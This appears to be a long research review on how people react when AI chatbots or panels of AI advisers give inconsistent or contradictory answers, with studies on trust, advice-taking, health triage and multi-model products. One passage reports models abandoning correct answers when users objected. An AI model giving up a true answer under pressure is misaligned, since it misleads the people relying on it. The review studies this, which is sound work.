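Losing trust in an AI system is not always harmful, but Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, warn that it may lead people to abandon tools that work. They gave 31 graduate students verbal reasoning questions and a chatbot whose replies varied in style, from bullet points to deliberately vague hints. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a correlation of 0.62), but noticing it had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.07).

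The first correlation is partly a product of the survey's wording. It asked whether inconsistencies had affected people's trust, so anyone who noticed none had little to report. The second correlation comes from too few people to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The replies also varied in presentation but not in facts, so the study is better evidence that inconsistent presentation annoys people than that contradictions make them abandon a good system.

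Whether a loss of trust helps or harms decisions depends on how often the AI deserved to be followed. Take the cases in which either the person or the AI is right, but not both, and let r be the share in which it is the AI. Suppose that a contradiction makes people less likely to switch to the AI's answer, by an amount d₁ when the AI is right and d₂ when it is wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − r) × d₂ − r × d₁

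In the Nobel experiment, d₁ was 24 percentage points and d₂ was 26. With those values, showing the contradiction helps only if r is below about 52%. Growing wary of the AI lowers people's accuracy by about 14 points if the AI is right in 80% of such cases, and raises it by about 11 points if the AI is right in 30%.

The relevant r is the system's accuracy on questions where it contradicts itself, which can be far below its overall accuracy. In the tests by Cicek and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, answers were right only about 45 to 54% of the time when a model's samples disagreed. At those rates, the discount would change accuracy by anywhere from a 1-point loss to a 4-point gain. This estimate is rough because it combines different models, questions and people, but it suggests that the loss of trust after a split often has little effect on accuracy. The loss of trust is clearly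 harmful when the split is an accident of sampling on a question the system usually answers correctly.

What people turn to instead of the AI matters just as much. People in the hedging experiment had the internet, which served them better than the AI did, while those in the Nobel experiment had only their own guesses. The person with the pain benefits from distrusting the chatbot if they call a nurse, but may be worse off if they just hope for the best.

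### Assistants that are always wrong

Trust can also be too high to begin with, and experience may not lower it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer. The percentages below are the share of students who ended up agreeing with the AI in the fifth conversation.

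| | AI always right before | AI right half the time | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students got no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the AI less persuasive on the fifth question. Each student had been unsure about that question, which made persuasion easier, so Jones and colleagues ran a tougher version with 420 people. There the AI argued for a wrong answer to the question that each person had been most confidently right about. Among people who talked with it and received feedback, a previously accurate AI persuaded 67% and a previously inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

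In the first experiment without feedback, people thought the always-right AI was wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both to the same extent. This is a good reason not to judge the effect of a contradiction from a trust questionnaire alone.

In that situation a contradiction would be a correction, because any trust in the always-wrong AI was misplaced. A contradiction is also one of the few signs of unreliability that people can notice without already knowing the answer. The experiments included a small test of how people respond to one, because the models had instructions to defend an assigned position but gave it up in 4% of conversations. On questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed, the AI persuaded 71% of people when it held its position and 8% when it abandoned it.

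Those reversals were unusually good evidence that the abandoned position was false. The models gave up a false position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend one, and a true position in only one of 1,467 conversations. A reversal by an ordinary chatbot is weaker evidence, since the chatbot may abandon a right answer just because the user objects.

Feedback also lowered reliance on the inaccurate AI while leaving the accurate one as persuasive as before, which contradictions have not been shown to do. A person who sees a contradiction learns only that at least one answer is wrong, and an AI that makes the same mistake every time gives no such warning.

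### Showing the split or stating the doubt

None of these experiments gave one group the contradictory answers and another group a single resolved answer with a statement of confidence. Lee and colleagues propose, but did not test, a mixture in which the system shows passages for its two leading answers and the percentage of samples supporting each. Contradictory answers and confidence statements can be compared only indirectly, using how often people followed the AI with and without each kind of warning.

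| Warning | Study | Followed the AI without it | Followed the AI with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages against one | Lee and colleagues | 95% | 70% |
| Contradiction inside a wrong answer | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 83% | 70% |
| Contradiction inside a right or wrong answer | Chen and colleagues | 85% | 62% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | 80% | 73% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | 85% | 71% |

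Contradictions seem to put people off more than hedges do, but the table isn't enough to establish this. The first row covers only people who initially disagreed with the AI, while the other rows cover everyone. The hedging figures compare answers within a group that had already become cautious, and the drop for "I'm not sure" was not significant on its own. The questions also differed, as did how freely people could look things up.

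A direct test would use the same questions and the same set of sampled answers for everybody. Some people would see every answer, some only the majority answer, and some the majority answer along with a probability of being correct that the developer had checked against questions with known answers. The researchers would need to include questions on which every sample is wrong, and to record separately how often people adopted right advice and how often they resisted wrong advice. A useful fourth group would see one answer together with the minority's reason. For example, telling the person with the pain "probably wait, 80% sure" leaves out the most useful sentence in the three replies, the one about pain moving to the lower right.

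## Experiments in which several AI advisers disagree

In the Nobel-laureate experiment by Lee and colleagues, the conflicting passages all came from one assistant. When the answers come from several advisers that appear to be separate, people can also side with one adviser against another or count how many advisers gave each answer.

Tsuchiya and Baba tested such panels on 348 online workers, who did the experiment in Japanese. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. Each time, they first made a prediction and rated their confidence, then read the advice and gave a final answer.

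The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of checks on the profile, such as whether the person is over 40. The researchers trained many slightly different trees on the same 500 cases and kept those that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, or 70%. People averaged 64% accuracy before seeing any advice. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three features that had most influenced that prediction.

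In the main study, 260 people had one, three or five advisers. Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although with about 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

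### What following the majority would have scored

The majority answer of three advisers is usually more accurate than a single adviser's, whether or not anyone sees the votes. The advantage of three advisers over one is therefore not yet a reason to show people the disagreement. It is fairer to compare people's scores with what they would have scored by always accepting the majority's answer.

That score can be estimated from the published averages. If people who first agreed with the majority stayed with it, the two policies differ only where the person first disagreed, and

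accuracy of always following the majority = people's accuracy + D × (r − s)

where D is the share of cases with an initial disagreement, r is how often the majority was right in those cases, and s is how often the person's final answer was right in them. With three advisers on the income task, people's final answers matched the majority's in 89% of cases, and they switched in 64% of initial disagreements, so D is about 0.11 ÷ 0.36, or 31%. They adopted 65% of the correct advice, kept 38% of their own correct answers and ended up right in 55% of the disagreements, which implies that r was about 63%. Following the majority would then have scored about 76%.

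| Task and panel | People's final accuracy | Always following the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one adviser | 70.6% | 70% |
| Income, three advisers | 73.7% | about 76% |
| Dating, one adviser | 64% | 70% |
| Dating, three advisers | 68% | about 75% |

The same method gives 69% and 72% for the single advisers, whose true accuracy was 70%, so it seems accurate to within a few points. The shortfall on income is small enough to be an error in the estimate. On dating, people would probably have done better by following the panel.

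The experiment had no group that saw the three answers resolved into one, but that group's accuracy can be estimated by assuming that people would have treated the resolved answer as they treated a single adviser. On income, where people adopted 59% of a single adviser's correct advice and kept 49% of their own correct answers, the estimate is about 74%, the same as when people saw all three answers. On dating, the estimate is about 66%, compared with the 68% people achieved with all three. Most of the benefit of three advisers therefore seems to come from a more accurate majority, and little from seeing the disagreement.

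### What one dissenting adviser changes

People responded strongly to whether the three advisers agreed. The table shows what they did when the majority contradicted their first answer.

| Task and vote | Switched to the majority | Adopted correct advice | Kept a correct answer of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 84% | 90% | 21% |
| Income, split | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 56% | 54% | 42% |
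| Reoffending, split | 28% | 31% | 75% |
| Dating, unanimous | 63% | 59% | 32% |
| Dating, split | 35% | 37% | 65% |

When the advisers disagreed, people became less likely to follow both bad and good advice. On the income task, they became 39 percentage points more likely to keep their own correct answer and 44 points less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a correct one. On the other two tasks, the first effect was somewhat larger than the second. The researchers did not choose which cases produced disagreement, and those cases were probably harder, so their difficulty may explain some of the caution.

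Unanimous advice didn't raise accuracy on the income task. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that this was because people were already accurate on those cases. The figures also imply that when a unanimous panel contradicted someone's first answer on income, the panel was right only about half the time. People nearly always switched to the panel's answer, so they went from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

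Comparing panel sizes shows that people responded to more than the vote margin, though under the simplest theory only the margin should matter.

| Votes for and against the majority's answer | Margin | Switched, income | Switched, reoffending | Switched, dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
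| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

When the majority's margin was the same, people followed it less if more advisers dissented. Different people saw the different panel sizes, so chance may explain some of the gaps, but the pattern held on all three tasks. A 3–2 majority persuaded fewer people than a single adviser did.

Some of that extra caution is sensible, because a close vote suggests a hard question. Parulekar and colleagues had four small language models answer each exam question three times, then measured how often the most common answer was right. It was right 49.6% of the time when it led by less than a quarter of the votes, as in a 3–2 split, 74.3% when it led by at least half of the votes without being unanimous, and 87.4% when all 12 answers agreed.

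People's confidence also depended on how far the advisers agreed. On a scale from 0 to 6, a unanimous panel of three raised confidence on income from 3.90 to 4.41, and a split panel lowered it from 3.47 to 3.26. With five advisers, a single dissenter left confidence roughly unchanged, while a 3–2 vote lowered it from 3.79 to 3.17.

Advice from five AI advisers improved accuracy on all three tasks when the advisers split 4–1, but on none when they split 3–2.

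### Two AI agents and a team that knows the subject

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who knew much more about their task. They ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team chose two AI agents from a pool of 16, which competitors had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the relevant questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams made 1,440 such decisions.

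| Way of answering | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer, without AI | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever agent was right, if either was | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

In this experiment, players did better than they would have by always choosing the better of the two agents' answers. When the team had been wrong and the agents disagreed, players usually recognized which agent was right. They also reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the agents had started with it. These results support showing the disagreement much more strongly than the prediction experiment does.

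Trivia probably favors showing the disagreement, because an experienced player who can't recall a name may still recognize it on sight and can check it against the clues in the question. A profile listing someone's age, occupation and working hours doesn't let people recognize the right answer this way. The tournament's writers also aimed for questions on which people and AI had different strengths. No team played with only one agent, so the tournament can't show how much the second answer added.

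Gor and colleagues report that teams that followed an answer on which both agents agreed were right 100% of the time, but this figure comes from a selected set of 682 decisions. In each, the team had revised its first answer, had faced a choice between different answers, and had at least one right answer among the candidates. If both agents agreed against the team, the right answer had to be either theirs or the team's. The 100% therefore means that in about 375 cases, no team gave up a right answer for a wrong one that the agents shared. It does not cover questions that everyone got wrong, because the selection removed them.

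The same selection applies to the other reasons players gave for their choices, which one of the researchers noted from recordings of the matches. In the 307 remaining decisions, players most often used their own knowledge, and when they did, they were right 90.9% of the time. They were right 83.3% of the time when they relied on the agents' explanations and 54.5% when they went by the confidence scores. The last figure comes from about 11 decisions, though it fits a wider finding that the agents' scores were of little use for choosing between conflicting answers.

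In the wider data, mistakes were concentrated where the agents disagreed. Teams that began wrong failed to take up an available right answer in 6.2% of cases when the agents disagreed and 0.7% when they agreed. Teams that began right abandoned their answer in 4.5% and 0.0% of cases. (The paper's text also mentions a rate above 10% when both agents agree on a wrong answer, but its detailed breakdown shows no such errors.)

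Teams did worst when one agent repeated their own mistake and the other gave the right answer. They kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 such cases (64.5%). When neither agent supported their mistake, they missed the right answer in only 2.0% of cases. Teams that were confident at the start kept the wrong answer 81% of the time. The number of cases is small, but the gap is very large. Someone with a pain in their side who hopes to stay at home is in a similar position if they read one answer advising them to wait and another advising them to seek care.

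A good reason could persuade players to abandon their answer even when a more confident agent supported it. In one match, the first agent backed the players' answer with 95% confidence, and the second gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players noticed that the second agent had cited the wording of the question, switched to its answer and were right. Across the tournaments, however, players often chose explanations because of superficial features. Quotation marks were the best single predictor of which explanation they chose, but were a weak sign that the answer was correct.

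### Three displays of the same disagreement

If reasons matter more than vote counts, whether showing a disagreement helps could depend on how the system presents the reasons. Parulekar and colleagues compared three displays in a study of 18 graduate students. Each student saw six questions about tax law, medicine or a short story, two in each display, for 108 trials in total.

- The debate transcript showed four models answering and replying to one another over three rounds.
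- The vote display showed 12 separate attempts in full, with a count of their answers.
- The consensus graph showed the best-supported chain of reasoning for the majority's answer and for the minority's, and stated how many of the 12 attempts contained each step.

The students had to identify the main point behind the majority's answer and the step where the two sides began to disagree, but they did not have to answer the original question.

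| Display | Reasoning points identified correctly | Median time per question | Median effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |
| Twelve attempts with votes | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Consensus graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |

The graph took significantly less effort than the vote display but did not improve understanding. The difference in time was just short of significance (p = 0.06). Of the 18 students, 14 preferred the graph.

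The majority was wrong on half of the questions, and each student saw one such question in each display. Parulekar and colleagues report only the combined results, so it is unknown whether any display made a wrong majority easier to spot. Even separate results would have measured only whether students understood the argument, because a reader can identify the central point of a wrong answer and still believe it.

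One of their worked examples suggests how showing reasons might help. The question concerned a tax rule that covers a child of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother, so the rule covered her if Bob was the taxpayer. Eight of 12 attempts treated Alice as the taxpayer, concluded that Bob was her uncle and gave the wrong answer. An eight-to-four count makes that answer look fairly safe. The graph also selected the wrong answer, but it showed the two readings of the family relationship side by side, so a careful reader could work out which was right.

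The counts beside each step can also mislead. In a medical example, six attempts named the wrong birth defect in a newborn. The graph still reached the right answer, but the count beside that step made a shared mistake look well supported.

### Conformity, confusion or anchoring

Conformity means moving towards a group's answer because the group holds it. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people take the group's agreement as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they want to avoid standing out. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, people gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials after everyone else in the room had given it. Unlike Asch's participants, someone guessing a stranger's income can't see the right answer, so following three advisers who agree may be reasonable.

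The prediction experiment supports the informational kind better. People followed the panel most on income, and they rated the AI as more intelligent on income than on dating. They reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.0 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also tested 88 new people with panels of three advisers that had photographs, names and a conversational tone, which should have strengthened any wish to fit in. Neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly. Still, one participant wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along."

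Separating informational conformity from plain vote counting is harder. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that if people had only counted votes, accuracy would have kept rising with the size of the panel. That doesn't follow if the advisers share their mistakes, because the majority answer from five may be barely more accurate than the majority answer from three. Tsuchiya and Baba also found that people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent, switched more often. But only three of the 18 correlations were significant, and about one would be by chance.

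They attribute the lack of any gain after 3–2 votes to confusion, and some participants did report it ("Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me"). But average confusion ratings did not differ significantly with the number of advisers on any task. On the income task, they were 2.40, 2.41 and 2.43 with one, three and five advisers. Those ratings cover all 50 cases, so confusion about the few closest votes might not show up in the averages. Still, people don't seem to have been guessing after those votes, since they kept their first answer in 70 to 79% of disagreements with the majority.

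Staying with a first answer in this way fits anchoring, the tendency of an initial judgment to influence the final one. The quiz teams are the clearest evidence, since a single agent's support was enough to keep most of them on a wrong answer when the right one was in front of them. Anchoring also explains why people keep their first answer, right or wrong, when a panel splits, because the panel usually includes an adviser who agrees with it.

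Keeping one's own answer can be reasonable when the advisers' vote is close. If a person is right 64% of the time, each adviser is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a one-vote majority against the person is right about 57% of the time and a 4–1 majority about 88%. On reoffending and dating, people switched after only about 40% of 4–1 votes against them. Shared errors would lower the 88%, but probably not enough to justify keeping their own answer so often.

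Both experiments may exaggerate anchoring, because they made people commit to an answer before seeing any advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom may have no first answer. In the quiz, teams that had no answer, or had little confidence in theirs, adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time.

### Separate advisers and instances of one model

The decision trees resemble instances of one model in two ways. They were trained with the same method on the same 500 cases, and differed because of random choices during training. They also agreed far more than independent advisers would. The reported averages imply that panels of three were unanimous on about two thirds of the income cases, compared with 37% for three independent advisers of the same accuracy. Easy cases and shared mistakes both increase agreement, as they do when a language model answers the same question repeatedly.

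In other ways the trees differ from a chatbot that contradicts itself. A tree always gives the same answer to the same profile and applies the same tests in every case. Two instances of a language model can swap positions when asked again, so neither is a dependable adviser. The quiz agents differ even more from such a chatbot, because different people built them on different models. Players learned which agents to trust, and the order in which they chose them roughly matched the agents' performance.

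The labels may also matter. Tsuchiya and Baba presented the trees as several AIs, which invites people to read agreement as independent confirmation. If the same answers were labelled "one AI, asked three times", people might rightly give agreement less weight. They might also take a split as a sign that the system was broken, whereas a split among separate advisers looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Parulekar and colleagues told their students that all the reasoning came from "an AI system", but didn't vary the description or measure trust. Showing the same answers to two groups under the two labels would separate the effect of the disagreement from that of its apparent source.

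## Contradictory answers in deployed systems and what developers do about them

People who ask a chatbot for advice at home usually see one answer and rarely learn that someone else got the opposite. A randomized trial of chatbots as medical advisers recorded such a case. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that nearly 1,300 people worked through scenarios written by doctors. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). One group asked a language model what was wrong and where to seek help, while a control group used other sources, such as a web search. The people with a language model made no better decisions than the control group.

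*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, the paper on the trial, reports that users often left out information the model needed, that replies mixed good advice with bad, and that small changes in a question could produce very different answers. In one extreme example, two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The first person could not have noticed the contradiction, because the second answer went to somebody else.

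### Tests of health advice

The models in that trial are now old. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones through the websites that patients use. They asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, then repeated them in new conversations about ten days later. Doctors compared each pair of answers, ignoring differences in wording that would not change what a patient did.

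| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice in substance | 141 | 134 | 127 |
| Difference that could change what the patient does | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Opposite or incompatible advice | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| First answer not clinically acceptable | 18 | 28 | 39 |

Outright contradictions were uncommon, but unacceptable answers were not, and a patient who received one and asked again would usually have received another. The published agreement statistics imply that roughly 15 of ChatGPT's 18 unacceptable first answers were followed by an unacceptable second answer, as were about 21 of Gemini's 28 and 28 of Grok's 39.

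The rates do not describe everyday use, because Xiao and colleagues chose emergencies for a third of the questions. The companies could also have changed their systems unnoticed between the two rounds, so some differences may be due to those changes rather than chance.

Adding a small detail to a question can change the answer more than repeating the question does. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

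In one case, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message described only his symptoms, all 16 replies included a banner offering a crisis line. When it also included normal results from routine blood tests, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide, none of the replies did. In another case, a man had a sore throat. Without test results, 13 of 16 replies sent him to a doctor within two days. With a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, all 16 told him to stay at home. The doctors who set the correct answers thought he could stay at home either way, but the system was at least responding to relevant evidence when it became less cautious.

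The system's advice also varied when the medical facts stayed the same. One case described a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. All 16 versions of the case gave the same symptoms and test results, but the system sent him to an emergency department in 11 and told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other five. Four of those five versions described him as Black and one as white. Across all the cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, but their data could not rule one out.

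A relative's reassurance had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 13.3% of replies when a relative had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all of the shifted advice was still acceptable, so a user might reasonably tolerate this contradiction.

### Which answer should a health chatbot keep?

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested three rules a chatbot could use to choose one answer after generating several about a user's symptoms. They tried the rules on 22 OpenAI models, using 45 real cases from people who had asked for advice online. They gave each model every case ten times, and the model had to choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

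A majority vote lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Taking the most urgent of the ten answers lowered it by 6 points, while taking the least urgent raised it by 4, because the models mostly erred by recommending too much care. When nine of the ten answers tell someone with a minor complaint to see a doctor, the tenth is often right. For one model, o4-mini-high, taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy on self-care cases from 48% to 77%.

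Choosing the least urgent of ten answers would be reckless for the person with the pain in their side, because one "wait" would override nine answers that said "go". The rule did well in the test partly because accuracy counts a needless appointment and a missed emergency as equal mistakes, and because only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. GPT-5 failed to recommend emergency care in two or three of its 20 answers to those two cases, depending on its settings. All of the failures concerned the same patient, so choosing the least urgent of the ten answers about that patient would have missed the emergency.

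### Taxes, voting and public services

In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults, the consumer organization Which? found that about one in five people who used AI always or often relied on it for medical advice, one in six for financial advice and just over one in ten for legal advice. Chatbots have given inconsistent answers to financial and civic questions too.

Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a 2026 test in which three staff members at the personal-finance company NerdWallet put seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The chatbots answered nearly all of the questions from an official tax quiz correctly, but gave contradictory answers when the testers asked for personal advice. Using the same prompt and fictional taxpayer, one tester got FreeTaxUSA as a chatbot's top choice of software, while another got TurboTax.

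Part of the variation came from context that the testers had tried to exclude. They began each conversation by telling the chatbot to forget earlier conversations and assume nothing about the tester. Some replies still used biographical details from previous questions, and others apparently used the location of the tester's internet connection to decide where the taxpayer should file.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, some on civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. More often, they presented outdated information as current or gave one nation's rules as if they applied across the United Kingdom, errors that a chatbot can repeat consistently from day to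 day.

The Open Data Institute also describes "high levels of inconsistency" after testing models on more than 22,000 questions about British public services. It means that the models answered some questions well and others badly, so the finding is not evidence that a person who asks the same question twice will get different answers.

### How people check an answer

A newspaper columnist who tried ChatGPT Health checked its answers in nearly every way an ordinary user can. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), he says he asked it to grade his heart health and got an F. When he challenged the grade, ChatGPT backed away from it. He then connected his medical records and got a D. When he later repeated the question several times, the grade ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave him grades from C to B-minus. He also sent the first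 report to his doctor, who told him that his risk of a heart attack was very low.

The user could tell from the repeated answers that the grade was unreliable, but not which grade to believe, and only the doctor settled the matter. ChatGPT forgot the user's age and sex in some conversations and did not always use his blood tests, so the answers were not independent readings of the same evidence.

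Most people probably do less. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those, the user visibly questioned it, either by checking ("What is your source?") or by challenging it with a correction or alternative.

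Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the most skeptical tenth had a questioning rate above 70%. People asking for technical help or information were more likely to have one of these skeptical conversations than people who wanted help with writing, perhaps because a failed computer command is easy to notice.

Overall, users responded in much the same way whether or not the chatbot's answer expressed uncertainty. Relative to carrying on, they were 10% more likely to check after an uncertain answer than after other answers, and 4% more likely to challenge. In technical conversations, they were slightly more likely to check after an uncertain answer and 14% less likely to challenge. These are associations, and the chatbots may have hedged on questions where users would have doubted the answer anyway. The findings still help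 balance the laboratory experiments on hedging, whose participants had a set question to answer and often knew that someone was studying their judgment.

None of this measures how people respond to a contradiction, because Biswas and Lin did not pick out answers that conflicted with earlier ones. Their logs also cover only the conversation itself, so someone who opens a new chat, asks another company's model or calls a nurse may look like someone who accepted the answer, and someone who gives up and leaves does not appear at all. The logs cannot show whether a person trusted the answer, clicked on a source or made a good decision. A language model did the labeling, although a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" ones.

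People who do check an answer often go back to the system they doubt, which is a weak test if the model backs down when challenged. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of them, most at the first objection. When Illingworth tried something similar with three false claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the models backed down.

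### People who consult several models

Asking a different model avoids that problem, and it is already common among some groups. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 383 people for *LLMartini*, and 93% reported using two or more models. The respondents' average age was 24, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

The researchers then gave 19 people a website that could send a question to four models at once. Over a week, the participants consulted an average of 3.26 models per question, and health and diet were among their most frequent topics. People would probably consult fewer models on their own, because the website made it easy to ask several and the study required heavy use.

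In interviews, participants described skimming the answers, comparing them and combining the parts they liked. They thought one or two models were enough to verify the answer to a factual question, but wanted more for creative work. They particularly valued "surprise", meaning a point they had not expected. One person took it as a sign that the model had "considered more comprehensively" and was more reliable. But an invented detail can also be surprising, and people who keep only the parts they like may drop an unwelcome warning.

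### Products that combine several answers

Shi and colleagues built a prototype, LLMartini, around these habits. It recommends showing the models' answers side by side if they differ greatly and merging them into one text if they overlap. Points that several models share appear in plain text, and points from a single model appear in that model's color. Where models make related but different statements, the prototype keeps both versions, and readers can switch between them using arrows that appear when they hover over the text.

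The prototype thus both merges answers and shows disagreement, but the disagreement is less visible. A reader who never moves the cursor over "wait until morning" might not find the alternative. Shi and colleagues treat the plain text as a sign of consensus and reliability, although models often share mistakes. In a test with 18 people, using the prototype took less time and effort than switching between browser tabs, and people liked it more. Those measures don't show whether people ended up with more accurate answers.

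Some deployed systems both show the disagreement and resolve it. Model Council, which the AI search company Perplexity introduced in February 2026, sends a question to three models, and a further model writes a single answer that points out where they agreed and where they differed. LLM Council, a small open-source program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in November 2025, displays each model's answer in a separate tab. It then has the models rank one another's anonymized answers, and a "chairman" model writes the final reply.

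Other products resolve the disagreement before the user sees it. Google introduced Deep Think for its Gemini app in August 2025 as a mode that explores several ideas in parallel and can revise or combine them before it answers. Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI released a month earlier, runs several agents on the same problem. Both give the user one answer without showing how many attempts reached each answer.

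The makers describe what each product is designed to do, but their descriptions don't show that a written summary of the disagreement is accurate or that anyone reads it. For example, a summary could report that the models "differ on urgency" but omit the symptom that led one of them to recommend seeking care immediately.

### The developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and take particular care where a mistake could have serious consequences. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, acknowledge what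 it does not know when that is relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

Suppose a chatbot has generated three answers about the pain, and two of them are "wait". Under either document, a reply of "wait" should mention the doubt, because the doubt could change what the person does and a mistake could do serious harm. But an ordinary chatbot generates only one of those answers, and its context contains no record of what the other two would have been. Bahuguna's tests of a small model also showed that a model's internal signals don't necessarily mark a dissenting answer as doubtful.

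The constitution notes that copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes can compound. It also says that an instance of Claude that directs others should treat their reports as information, not as instructions. But neither the constitution nor the 2025 editions of the Model Spec has a rule for what to tell a user when two instances have given opposite answers.

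The companies came closer to taking a position on contradictions in their responses to the columnist. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary. OpenAI said that it could not reproduce the wide swings, that ChatGPT might weigh sources of data differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make the answers more stable. But if the columnist had received an F every time, the grade would have been just as wrong, and he would have had one less reason to doubt it.

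## Experiments with human experts who disagree and forecasts that change

When a chatbot tells someone in pain "wait" and later "go", the person becomes less sure what is wrong, learns that at least one answer is mistaken, and may begin to doubt the chatbot itself. Most experiments with AI measured these effects together. Older research on human experts and weather forecasts can separate them, because the researchers held the amount of uncertainty fixed and varied only whether the sources agreed, or whether they turned out to be right.

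### A vague answer that both sources share

Suppose two doctors both say that a treatment helps somewhere between 30% and 70% of patients. Two others give exact figures, but one says 30% and the other says 70%. Both pairs cover the same range. In three studies, Smithson (1999, *Conflict aversion*) asked people about pairs of equally believable sources that differed in this way. People generally preferred the sources that agreed on something vague, and they considered the conflicting sources less credible.

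Smithson proposed that this conflict aversion arises because disagreement makes people suspect the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one source. A person who hears the same vague answer twice can accept it and has to deal only with the uncertainty.

The preference depended on the stakes. People clearly avoided conflict when the possible outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. They preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely. People may therefore be only weakly averse to conflict on a question like the pain in the side. However, conflicting sources lost credibility regardless of the stakes, so people may welcome a second opinion while thinking less of both sources.

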